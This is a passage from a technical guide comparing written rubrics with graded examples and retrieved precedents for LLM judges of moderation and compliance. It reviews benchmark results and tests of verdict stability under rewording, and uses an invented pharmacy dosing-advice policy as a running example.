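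Majumdar and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of models using Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. On the flagged posts, it was 0.78 for Gemma and Qwen with the full policy and 0.82 for Gemma and Gemini with typical examples. Because the pairs are different, these figures can't show that examples make judges more consistent.

Comparing the two formats on the same model is more useful. Gemma gave 82.4% of the flagged posts the same label under both standards. It called 27 posts safe with the policy but harmful with the examples, and the human labels matched the policy verdict for 22 of them. Several of these posts contained mild profanity or heated political argument, which the policy's detailed rules expressly allow.

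ModerationBench did not test the full policy and the examples together. It also can't show the effect of examples without any written standard, because the label definitions were always in the prompt.

### Safety models trained on another standard

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two models that developers had trained to detect unsafe content. These models learned a standard from thousands of labelled cases, so they are judges calibrated by examples even before anyone gives them a policy. The question is whether a written policy can then change that standard.

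Meta's Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4 Scout, the general model Majumdar and colleagues used for comparison, reached 0.44 with the Bluesky policy. Llama Guard often failed to flag targeted insults and nudity even when the policy in its prompt expressly covered them. The written policy also helped by reducing the share of posts from verified organizations that Llama Guard flagged from 15.3% to 4.5%, but Scout flagged only 2.0%.

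Shieldstral, a small model from Mistral, was trained to accept any policy the user supplies. In the random sample, it caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all the posts. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general Mistral model. The low score may be partly because the researchers had to ask about each of ten harm labels in a separate call and flag a post if any call crossed the threshold, so false flags could accumulate.

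Two models are too few to conclude that specialist judges perform poorly in general. But a developer considering one for a company policy should test it against an ordinary model with the same policy in its prompt.

### Adding past decisions to written rules

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, ran the most careful of the three tests, though on an unusual kind of judge. They used Jev and Laya, two systems that read ordinary text but return a typed answer (a choice from a list, a probability or a score) instead of writing text. A moderation program can use such an answer directly. However, these judges don't reason in words before they answer, so their results may not carry over to models that do.

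In two of the benchmarks, the judge must name the rule that a text breaks or answer that it breaks none. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues built the first, *PluRule*, from 13,371 rule violations in 1,989 Reddit communities, each paired with a compliant comment from the same discussion. Mazzoni and Failla used it twice, once with the six largest communities and once with nearly all of the official test set. The second, *HateModerate* (2023), tests whether a judge conforms to Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories.

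Mazzoni and Failla first gave each system all the written rules, then added the five most similar past cases with their verdicts. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right. They calculated the changes before rounding.

| Benchmark | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Change | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, six large communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | +12.35 | 38.1 | 36.7 | −1.4 |
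| Reddit, test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | +5.20 | 35.8 | 37.1 | +1.4 |
| Facebook policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | +22.20 | 6.2 | 15.5 | +9.3 |

Jev did clearly better with the cases every time. Laya also improved on the Facebook policy, but from a very low start. With the rules alone, it flagged every sentence and hardly ever named the right category.

Most of Jev's gain on the Facebook policy came from naming the right category. On the simpler question of whether a sentence broke any rule, its accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 76.6%. In the six Reddit communities, accuracy on that question rose from 64.4% to 71.1%. A developer who needs only a yes-or-no verdict should expect gains of about this size.

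#### Why the permitted answers must stay the same

On the Reddit test set, Jev was right 58.3% of the time with past cases alone, compared with 53.6% with cases and rules. But when Jev had only the cases, Mazzoni and Failla also shortened its list of possible answers to the rules that the retrieved comments had broken plus "no rules broken", so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the written rules did harm.

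The shorter list makes compliant comments easier to judge, because there are fewer rules to choose by mistake, but it makes some violations impossible to judge correctly because the right rule is missing. For violations of rules against reposting, the correct rule was on the short list only 12% of the time. With the short list, Jev recognized more compliant comments than with the full one (90.0% compared with 63.2%) but named the right rule for fewer violations (26.5% compared with 43.9%). Half the comments in this benchmark are compliant, so a judge that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. The short list made Jev more likely to give that answer and raised its score.

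Isolating the effect of the written rules requires comparing two conditions that both use the short list. In that comparison, adding the rules to the cases changed Jev's accuracy from 72.5% to 71.1% in the large communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the test set, and from 50.9% to 50.8% on the Facebook policy. So adding rules to the cases didn't improve accuracy, at least when the answers on offer already came from the cases, whereas adding cases to the rules improved it a lot.

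Mazzoni and Failla tested whether the names of the rules on the short list served as a brief rubric by replacing the Facebook policy's category names with arbitrary codes. Jev did slightly better with the codes, at 52.5%, so it must have learned the categories mainly from the cases.

### Why the results differ

A natural explanation is that precedents help most when the right answer depends on a community's past decisions, and least when annotators applied a written taxonomy. No set of guidelines records everything that moderators do, but a judge given the same definitions as the annotators should be able to imitate them easily. Chen and Zhang's large gains and the tie on ModerationBench both fit this explanation.

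The explanation can't be right as it stands, because two benchmarks are exceptions to it. The Facebook benchmark's labels follow a written taxonomy with 41 categories, yet precedents gave their largest gain there. r/AmItheAsshole is a weaker exception in the opposite direction. Its answers were past moderation decisions, but the gain from binding precedents was not significant.

One part of it survives, which concerns who labelled the examples.

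| Test | Who or what set the correct answers | Source of the examples | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | Moderators' decisions or a group's ratings | The same | Large gain over rules in four of five groups |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Researchers who applied Bluesky's definitions | Bluesky's moderation service | Tie with the full policy for the best model |
| Mazzoni and Failla, Facebook policy | The benchmark's labels | The same benchmark's training set | Jev gained 22 points over rules alone |

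In ModerationBench, the judge with the full policy received the definitions that the annotators had used, while the judge with examples received verdicts from Bluesky's service. The annotators found 16.3% of the posts flagged by that service to be safe. If the examples were similar, the annotators would have rejected about one in six of the "harmful" verdicts. This explanation is an inference, because none of the three papers varied only the source of the examples.

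The quality of the written standard matters too. When Majumdar and colleagues gave their models only the label definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Chen and Zhang compared precedents with public community guidelines, which leave out many of a community's unwritten norms. Precedents may have done so well in their experiment because the guidelines were incomplete. They didn't test a fuller set of rules, so nobody knows how much of the 20 to 30 point advantage would remain.

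Jev's two Reddit results probably differ because some communities had more close precedents than others. Jev could search hundreds of discussions in each of the six large communities, but only a few in many of the others in the test set. Mazzoni and Failla repeated the experiment in the large communities using only the official training data as precedents, and a version of Jev with longer inputs still gained 11 to 13 points. The larger gain therefore doesn't depend on searching test cases for precedents. The communities also have different rules, however, so the amount of precedent isn't established as the cause.

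Some judges use examples better than others. Both 2026 papers support this directly, since Jev and Laya received identical cases and Gemini stayed accurate where weaker models did not. Neither paper explains what the better judges do differently.

### Why similar examples caused over-flagging

The most similar examples were the worst choice in ModerationBench. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Wrong flags for rudeness more than doubled. But when Mazzoni and Failla ran Jev on posts from the same benchmark, using the five most similar posts as examples raised its recall from 72.9% to 84.0% and its precision slightly, from 73.5% to 74.8%.

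They also report AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful post higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Jev's AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.936, so the examples made it better at telling harmful posts from safe ones, not just stricter.

The difference most likely comes from how each team picked its similar posts. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved ten for every harm label, whatever the post under review was like. If a user swore about a football result, the prompt would contain ten similar posts that the service had flagged as rude, ten from each of the other harm labels, and ten safe posts from verified organizations, which rarely swear. Every post gets this same lopsided mixture of labels, so the judge can't use the mixture to tell whether a post is harmful. The football post would also resemble only the harmful examples, which would push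 the judge towards calling it harmful.

Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five nearest posts regardless of their label. The posts nearest to a harmless complaint about football would mostly be other harmless complaints, so the mixture of labels is evidence about the new post's label. The annotators who labelled the retrieved posts also set the correct answers.

Majumdar and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the similar examples led models to match superficial words and images. But neither team tested whether the mixture of labels was a cause, and their experiments differ in other ways. For instance, Mazzoni and Failla replaced images with written descriptions and gave Jev no written policy in this test.

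They may also have overestimated the benefit of similar posts, because they pooled all four sets, which differ greatly in how often posts are harmful. A post from a university probably has other institutional posts as its neighbours, all of them safe. The neighbours' labels can therefore reveal which set a post came from, and that information would not exist on a live platform. A test on the random posts alone would be more convincing, though it would need many more than 1,000 of them.

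A sensible mixture of examples doesn't always help. On two benchmarks of offensive language, Mazzoni and Failla gave Laya the five nearest posts as examples in the same way. The share of posts it labelled offensive rose from 34% to 74% on one benchmark and from 61% to 97% on the other. Laya's AUROC fell on both, while Jev's rose on both with the same examples, though by only 0.005 on the second.

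If the pharmacy retrieves a fixed number of violations for every transcript, it should therefore also retrieve compliant transcripts that are just as similar. The boundary pairs described earlier meet this condition, because the reply that points to one row of the table is always retrieved with the reply that quotes the whole table.

### Running a fair comparison

To compare the two formats on its own policy, the pharmacy should have the same pharmacists grade both the example transcripts and the transcripts that test the judge. Otherwise the example format may do worse only because its examples reflect a different person's standard, as may have happened in ModerationBench.

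Both formats should also have the same labelling budget. Chen and Zhang's precedents needed no new labelling because moderators had already made the decisions, but a pharmacist has to spend time grading every new transcript. Writing a rubric also takes time, and a good one draws on graded cases. The pharmacy could allow each format the same 200 graded transcripts and ten hours of a pharmacist's time. One pharmacist would spend the ten hours writing criteria and clarifying unclear points, and another would spend ten hours choosing examples and writing reasons for their verdicts.

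The judge should then run under four conditions on the same held-out transcripts:

| Condition | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The policy clause as it stands |
| Rubric | The clause and the written criteria |
| Examples | The clause and the graded examples |
| Both | The clause, the criteria and the examples |

The baseline shows whether either format was worth the effort. Most developers would use both formats together, and only Mazzoni and Failla included that condition with a full set of rules. The model, the permitted answers and the number of calls should be the same in every condition. If the example condition uses 15 calls and a vote, the rubric condition should too.

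For retrieved precedents, the majority verdict of the nearest cases is also worth calculating without a language model, as Chen and Zhang did. If it does as well as the judge, the search accounts for all of the judge's performance. A single run can also compare binding with advisory precedents by asking the judge which cases apply and then asking for its own verdict, as Chen and Zhang did with people.

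The test needs more violations than most developers expect. If two formats are equally good and disagree on a fifth of violations, a test with 24 violations measures the difference in recall to within about 18 percentage points. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 300 violations. At the pharmacy's rate of one violation in ten transcripts, that would mean grading about 3,000 transcripts.

If the pharmacy only wants to know which format is better, it can run both judges on thousands of ungraded transcripts and have the pharmacists grade only the ones on which the judges disagree, without showing them which judge gave which verdict. This saves the pharmacists time. When both judges give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so those transcripts don't affect the difference in accuracy between them.

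Suppose the judges disagree on 200 of 5,000 transcripts, and pharmacists grade those 200. The rubric judge alone flags 120, of which 40 are violations. The example judge alone flags the other 80, of which 50 are violations. The example judge therefore catches 10 more violations and raises 50 fewer false flags. This method doesn't detect violations that both judges missed, so the pharmacy still needs a random graded sample to find out whether the better judge is good enough to use.

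## Testing whether verdicts stay the same

A judge that is accurate on average may still change some of its verdicts when someone tidies the rubric's wording or swaps one graded example for another. Those verdicts depend partly on choices that have nothing to do with the policy. A developer can measure how often this happens by running the judge on the same transcripts with different wordings or examples.

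### The three-step test

1. Run the identical prompt twice and count how many verdicts change. This measures the judge's noise.
2. Reword the rubric without changing its meaning, run the judge again, and count the changes.
3. Change the rubric's meaning so that certain verdicts ought to change, and check that those verdicts change and the others don't.

Repeating the prompt is necessary because judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output every time. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran five judges at this setting, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts differed between identical runs.

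Suppose the pharmacy's judge changes its verdict on 3% of transcripts when the prompt stays the same and on 8% when someone rewords the rubric. The rewording then accounts for about 5 percentage points of the change. With 200 transcripts, the margin of error is about 4 points. The pharmacy can reduce it by running thousands more transcripts, since a pharmacist doesn't need to grade them for this test. It should also check which verdicts changed. Five points is 10 transcripts in 200, but if all 10 were violations, the rewording would have changed the verdict on half of the 20 violations in the sample.

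Testers need to change the rubric's meaning as well as its wording, because a judge that ignores the rubric, such as one that answers "complies" to everything, will pass the rewording test. Under the pharmacy's second question, pointing to one row of a dosing table counts as picking out a dose. For this test, the pharmacy could reverse this rule. The judge should then pass the replies that only point to a row and keep its other verdicts the same. A small change like this is more informative than a general instruction to be stricter, because the pharmacists can list in advance the verdicts that should change.

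### Noise can hide the effect of wording

Subtracting the noise makes a noisy judge look more stable than it is. For one transcript, let $p$ be the probability that the judge flags it under the original wording, and $q$ the probability under the new wording. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of these gives

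$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If the new wording takes a transcript from never flagged to always flagged, the change counts as 1. If it raises the chance of a flag from 40% to 70%, the change counts as only 0.09.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries, both through a direct connection and through an agent program that submitted items in batches of 50. With the agent program, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between two wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The gap between these two rates, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 20.6 percentage points to 12.4, although the judge had become less reliable on both measures.

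They disregard any result where a judge's repeated verdicts match less than 90% of the time, which seems sensible. The pharmacy should also run the test in the software that will run the judge, and run both wordings more than once. If it repeats only the original, the subtraction can give a negative number, because the judge's verdicts may vary more under one wording than the other.

### Rewording the rubric

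Weng and colleagues ran the test closest to compliance judging. Their judges read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then decided whether the agent's behaviour was safe. A language model rewrote the policy in three ways: it changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions from the clauses they qualify to a section at the front. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite kept the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other aspects of its meaning.

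The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The four middle columns give the changes beyond the judge's noise.

| Judge | Identical prompt | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three rewrites | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
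| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Rewording changed few verdicts. It had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol, by far the strongest of the five judges, but that judge was also among the noisiest, which could hide a small effect. For three of the four small judges, moving the exceptions did the most harm. A developer who reorganizes a long policy should therefore repeat the test even if every clause stays the same.

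Results for one policy don't carry over to another. When Weng and colleagues switched to a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of the small judges to the most affected. Each judge also changed its verdicts on a mostly different set of records. The pharmacy therefore can't rely on a published ranking of judges by stability and has to test its own judge on its own policy.

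JudgeSense covers many more judges, 25 from six providers, though none from OpenAI. Each of its 880 items has two wordings of the instruction, and every judge was given each wording twice. The instructions are only a sentence or two long, such as a request to say whether a statement is factually correct, so the results may not hold for a full rubric. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement.

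With noise subtracted, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they checked facts with a yes or no, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't count models from the same company as independent evidence, because such models are trained similarly. Under that rule, only the effects on coherence and facts were reliably larger than 2 points.

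Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. Merging the ratings into two groups, with 4 and 5 as "high", reduced the loss from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one level. This is another reason to prefer yes/no criteria for compliance. A larger model isn't necessarily more stable. Among three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the loss from rewording fell steadily with size on only one of the four tasks, choosing the better of two responses.

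Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt and measured agreement across the wordings with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but averaged 0.40 across wordings in their main results, though they give 0.24 elsewhere in the paper.

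Some of this drop probably reflects differences in meaning between the prompts. Annotators rated how far pairs of prompts asked for the same evaluation, and the average was 76 out of 100. For example, one prompt asks whether a reply is understandable, while its supposed equivalent sets a higher standard by asking whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same answer, as is likely when judging whether replies are understandable. But differences in meaning can't explain the whole drop, because ten human annotators who worked from the same wordings had a kappa of 0.80.

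Instability like this can also affect comparisons between systems. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models on factual questions, using five wordings of the prompt. GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third, and one Qwen model's ranged from first to fourth. But on one set of open-ended conversations, the ranking never changed. If the pharmacy uses its judge to choose between two versions of the assistant, it should check that the same version wins under at least one other wording.

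### Renumbering the scale

Rubrics with numerical scales are especially well suited to rewording tests, because the numbers are only names for the levels. If 5 means "excellent" and 1 means "poor", a judge that rates a text excellent should still do so after the two numbers are swapped, by returning 1 instead of 5.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested the effect of reversing the scoring scale on seven judges and five benchmarks, for 35 combinations. They ran the normal scale twice and the reversed scale once, then converted the reversed scores back. In 34 of the 35 combinations, exact agreement was lower between the normal and reversed scales than between the two normal runs, and in 30 the gap was more than 2 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave news summaries the same score 90.1% of the time when the normal scale was repeated and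 65.2% of the time when it was reversed.

Reversing the scale also affects newer judges. On the same summaries, agreement fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 4 31B and 4.2 points for GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 is more robust, although the two judges gave the same score on both scales almost equally often (80.8% for Gemma and 81.9% for GPT-5.4). Their conclusion is shaky because GPT-5.4 agreed with itself only 86.2% of the time on the normal scale, compared with 97.7% for Gemma. GPT-5.4's figure is below the 90% cut-off in JudgeSense, so noise may be hiding part of the effect.

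Verdicts were mostly more stable on criteria that a judge can check against a source. Six of the seven judges lost the least agreement on whether a summary was consistent with its article, and the most on coherence or relevance. Subasic and colleagues also found higher agreement across wordings on whether an answer followed from the evidence than on the general quality of a dialogue. So verdicts on the pharmacy's question about whether a dose is on the label should be more stable than verdicts on its question about picking out a dose for a particular person. On another benchmark, however, safety was the second most affected of the capabilities Kim and colleagues examined, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

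For a yes/no criterion, a developer can reverse the meaning of "yes" instead of reversing numbers. The pharmacy could ask in one version whether a reply picks out a dose for a particular person, and in the other whether it avoids doing so. If verdicts conflict more often between the two versions than between identical runs, and the extra conflicts are mostly "yes" to both, the judge favours "yes". If the judge just passes more replies under one version, it may be misreading the negative wording, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the HealthBench example.

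### Changing the rubric's meaning

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "must not" to "should avoid". This changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of verdicts. The five judges clearly used the policy, because 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Even Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most sensitive to wording, changed more than four times as many verdicts when the policy became lenient as when it was reworded. The difference between judges is more worrying. DeepSeek changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku on samples from the same benchmark, so at least one of them must have changed too many or too few. The direction of the changes isn't enough to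 tell which. Before running the test, the pharmacists should therefore list the verdicts that ought to change.

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1, which is less useful than the separate figures. GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70, although it showed no effect from rewording and responded perfectly to the lenient policy. It lost points only because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut records whose policy had been rewritten without changing its meaning. But about half of the records were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so if verdicts changed at random, about 30% of the changes would fall in this category.

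A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, did far worse in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026). It judged responses by Gemma and Llama models to 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using both the original criteria and versions that Mistral-7B had rewritten to mean the opposite. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's.

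The true failure rate may be lower than these figures, because reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. Suppose a criterion requires a response to recommend seeing a doctor, and the rewritten version requires it to advise against seeing one. A response that doesn't mention doctors fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. Bagaria and colleagues checked the rewritten criteria by hand, but a qualitative check may miss such cases. Qwen2.5-7B is also a very small model from 2024. Even so, a judge that kept its verdict in more than two-thirds of these cases could score very well on a rewording test, and a developer who ran only that test might choose it for its stability.

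They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which ones, so this result alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses.

### Changing the examples

The three steps work for graded examples too. A developer can repeat the prompt, then reorder the examples or replace them with similar ones that have the same verdicts, and then reverse some of the examples' verdicts to see whether the judge's verdicts change to match. In the pharmacy's case, the last step would mean marking the reply that points to the 30 kg row as compliant, with a new reason, and checking the verdicts on similar replies.

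The clearest recent evidence concerns the balance of verdicts among the examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The researchers kept 200 answers from each of two benchmarks fixed and changed only the four graded examples in the judge's prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers the judge accepted.

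| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (another set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human verdicts | 56.5 | 63.5 |

With three accepted examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Three rejected examples did not cause a similar shift towards rejecting. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that accepted examples had more effect because the judge already tended to accept answers, but they didn't measure this directly. The evidence comes from one small judge and a single set with three accepted examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets.

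If the pattern holds for compliance, the danger is that the judge will miss violations. About 90% of the pharmacy's transcripts comply, so four examples picked at random would include at least three compliant ones about 95% of the time. Half of the six examples chosen earlier are violations, which avoids this imbalance.

Balanced examples don't make individual verdicts stable, though. The two balanced sets gave almost the same acceptance rate on NExT-QA, but the judge wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42 with the first set, compared with 33 and 36 with the second. At least 13 of the 200 verdicts (6.5%) must therefore have changed. The same calculation for MSVD-QA gives at least 15 (7.5%). The true numbers could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

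Ahmad and colleagues also compared five examples, each used alone, and the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%. In this comparison, the model that answered the questions also received the examples, which may have changed its answers, so the range does not measure the judge's stability.

The over-flagging with similar examples in ModerationBench showed that a developer's choice of examples can matter a lot. The evidence on order is older. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed because a 2022 study by Yao Lu and others had found that reordering examples could change a model's accuracy by up to 30 points. That study tested classification, not judging, and its models are long out of date. The interview-scoring study described earlier, which also used older models, found that scores drifted towards the last example's score. None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of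 order on a current judge.

There is also little evidence on whether judges follow the verdicts in their examples. Ahmad and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sewon Min and others, who found that the mix of labels among the examples affected a model's output more than whether the labels were correct. A judge that behaved this way would fail the third step, because reversing the verdicts of a boundary pair leaves the mix unchanged.

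### Comparing the two kinds of instability

In Weng and colleagues' main test, rewording a policy changed 1.1% to 7.6% of the small judges' yes/no verdicts after subtracting noise. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, swapping one balanced set of examples for another changed at least 6.5% to 7.5% of yes/no verdicts. That judge always returned the more probable answer, so there was little noise to subtract. Taken at face value, these results show that the choice of examples changes verdicts at least as much as the wording of a rubric does. An unbalanced set can have a much larger effect, and it moved the overall acceptance rate by 20 to 30 points.

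This comparison is weak because the judges, tasks and measures all differ. Llama 3.1 8B is older and probably less stable than any of Weng and colleagues' judges, and might have done just as badly with a reworded policy. New examples, unlike an equivalent rewording, also give the judge new information about the standard, so some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements. None of the studies cited here measured both kinds of instability on the same items with the same judge.

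The pharmacy could do this itself with two equivalent wordings of the rubric and two balanced sets of examples that cover the same points. It would run each of the four prompts twice on the same few thousand transcripts, measure how much the verdicts change between wordings and between example sets, subtract the noise from each, and compare the results. Unlike a comparison of accuracy, this requires no new grading.

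### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is to interpret the rubric once and reuse that interpretation. In RULERS, the method Hong, Yao and colleagues present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), a language model first turns the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, with rules on what evidence to quote. The software stores this checklist and uses it unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes its evidence. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the results into scores with a similar distribution to the human ones. RULERS therefore combines a written rubric with graded examples, although the judge never sees the examples.

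Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with a plain request for a score, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. The middle column shows the results when only the final adjustment from RULERS is applied to the plain scores.

| Task | Plain score | Plain score, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
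| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| English learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The adjustment alone produced more than half of the gain on summaries and text written from data. The checklist and quoted evidence mattered more on essays. When Hong and colleagues had the judge interpret the raw rubric from scratch each time, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.07, but these drops are within the margin of error.

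The figures measure agreement with people, not consistency. Hong and colleagues also reworded and reordered the rubrics, and report that RULERS' agreement with people stayed fairly stable. But individual verdicts can change while overall agreement stays the same, as happened with the two balanced sets of examples. Storing a checklist stops its wording from changing by accident, but another equally good checklist might still lead to different verdicts, so the pharmacy would still have to run the rewording test.

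Averaging over several wordings deals with the problem more directly. On three datasets with human ratings, scores from Subasic and colleagues' default prompt correlated with people's at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Averaging the scores from five wordings raised these correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed raised them further, up to 0.63, but this drops many of the hardest items. They didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging each item five times.

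A vote would matter less for a yes/no judge. On yes/no tasks, the default wording matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, so voting would change about one verdict in 20 at five times the cost. The pharmacy could save money by running two wordings and using further wordings or a pharmacist only for transcripts on which the two disagree.

For numerical scales, Kim and colleagues averaged the normal score with the score from a reversed scale, after converting the latter back to the normal scale. Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.003 to 0.040 on a measure similar to Kendall's tau. On benchmarks that compare pairs of answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, usually by 3 points or less. The comparison was with a single score, so part of these gains may again come from judging twice.

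A developer can also use disagreement between a judge's repeated runs to decide which cases people should review. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B mark pupils' science answers ten times each as correct or incorrect. The system kept a mark only if enough of the ten runs agreed, and otherwise passed the answer to a person. Raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased accuracy on the answers it kept from 77.4% to 81.1%, but reduced the share it kept from 98.2% to 85.6%.

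By these figures, the judge had been wrong on nearly half of the additional answers it passed to people, so disagreement between runs is a good sign that the judge may be wrong. But most errors remained, and even when at least 95% of the runs agreed, the judge was wrong on 18.9% of answers because it made the same mistake almost every time. With five possible marks instead of two, Deng and colleagues had to leave 46% of the answers to people to reach 64.1% accuracy.

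## Testing transfer to a changed policy or a new domain

Suppose the pharmacy decides that its assistant may now point to one row of a dosing table. A year later it opens a veterinary branch with its own rules, and then its supplier retires the judging model. Any of these changes can make an accurate judge inaccurate, and the work needed to fix it depends on whether the judge uses a written rubric or graded examples.

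| Change | Written rubric | Graded examples in a prompt or library | Judge trained on graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised policy | Edit the text | Find and regrade the affected examples | Regrade the affected data and train again |
| New domain with its own policy | Write a new rubric | Grade a new set of examples | Grade a new training set and train again |
| New judging model | Keep the text, test it, perhaps reword it | Keep the grades, test the choice of examples again | Train the new model on the old grades |

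A revised policy also makes some of the human reference grades out of date. If the pharmacists don't regrade the affected transcripts, a judge that applies the new rule correctly will look worse than one that ignores it.

The dosing table change requires only a small edit to the rubric, from "Pointing to one row of a dosing table counts" to "Pointing to one row of a dosing table does not count". In the six graded examples, the pharmacists would change one verdict and its reason. They would also need a new boundary pair, because both replies about the 30 kg child would now comply.

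### How a library of precedents votes

Revising a policy takes much more work when there are thousands of stored precedents. Lu and colleagues designed CaseLaw for this situation at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social network. Moderators change the policy by relabelling past cases, without changing the models.

A model called NoteCap turns each post into a structured description, with suspicious passages quoted word for word. A program then retrieves the 16 stored cases with the most similar descriptions. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case votes, a person reviews the post.

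Lu and colleagues set each threshold using separate graded posts, balancing missed violations against false flags. Cases whose risk is only implied get higher thresholds, so they count only when a post is a very close match.

In an invented example with five precedents, the old policy still applies. A parent says their child weighs 25 kg, and the pharmacy's assistant points to one row of the label's table.

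| What the assistant did in the precedent | Verdict | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed to the 30 kg row | Violates | 0.94 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Told a user which line of an age table applied to her | Violates | 0.90 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Quoted the whole weight table | Complies | 0.92 | 0.95 | No |
| Quoted the adult dose from a packet | Complies | 0.83 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Explained what a children's painkiller is for | Complies | 0.78 | 0.85 | No |

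The verdict is "violates", by two votes to one. Without the thresholds it would have been "complies", by three to two. When the pharmacy relaxes its rule, the pharmacists relabel the first two precedents, and the same three votes now give "complies". The verdict is still right if they overlook one of the two, but if they overlook both, the judge keeps applying the old rule.

### A revision that changed one label in five

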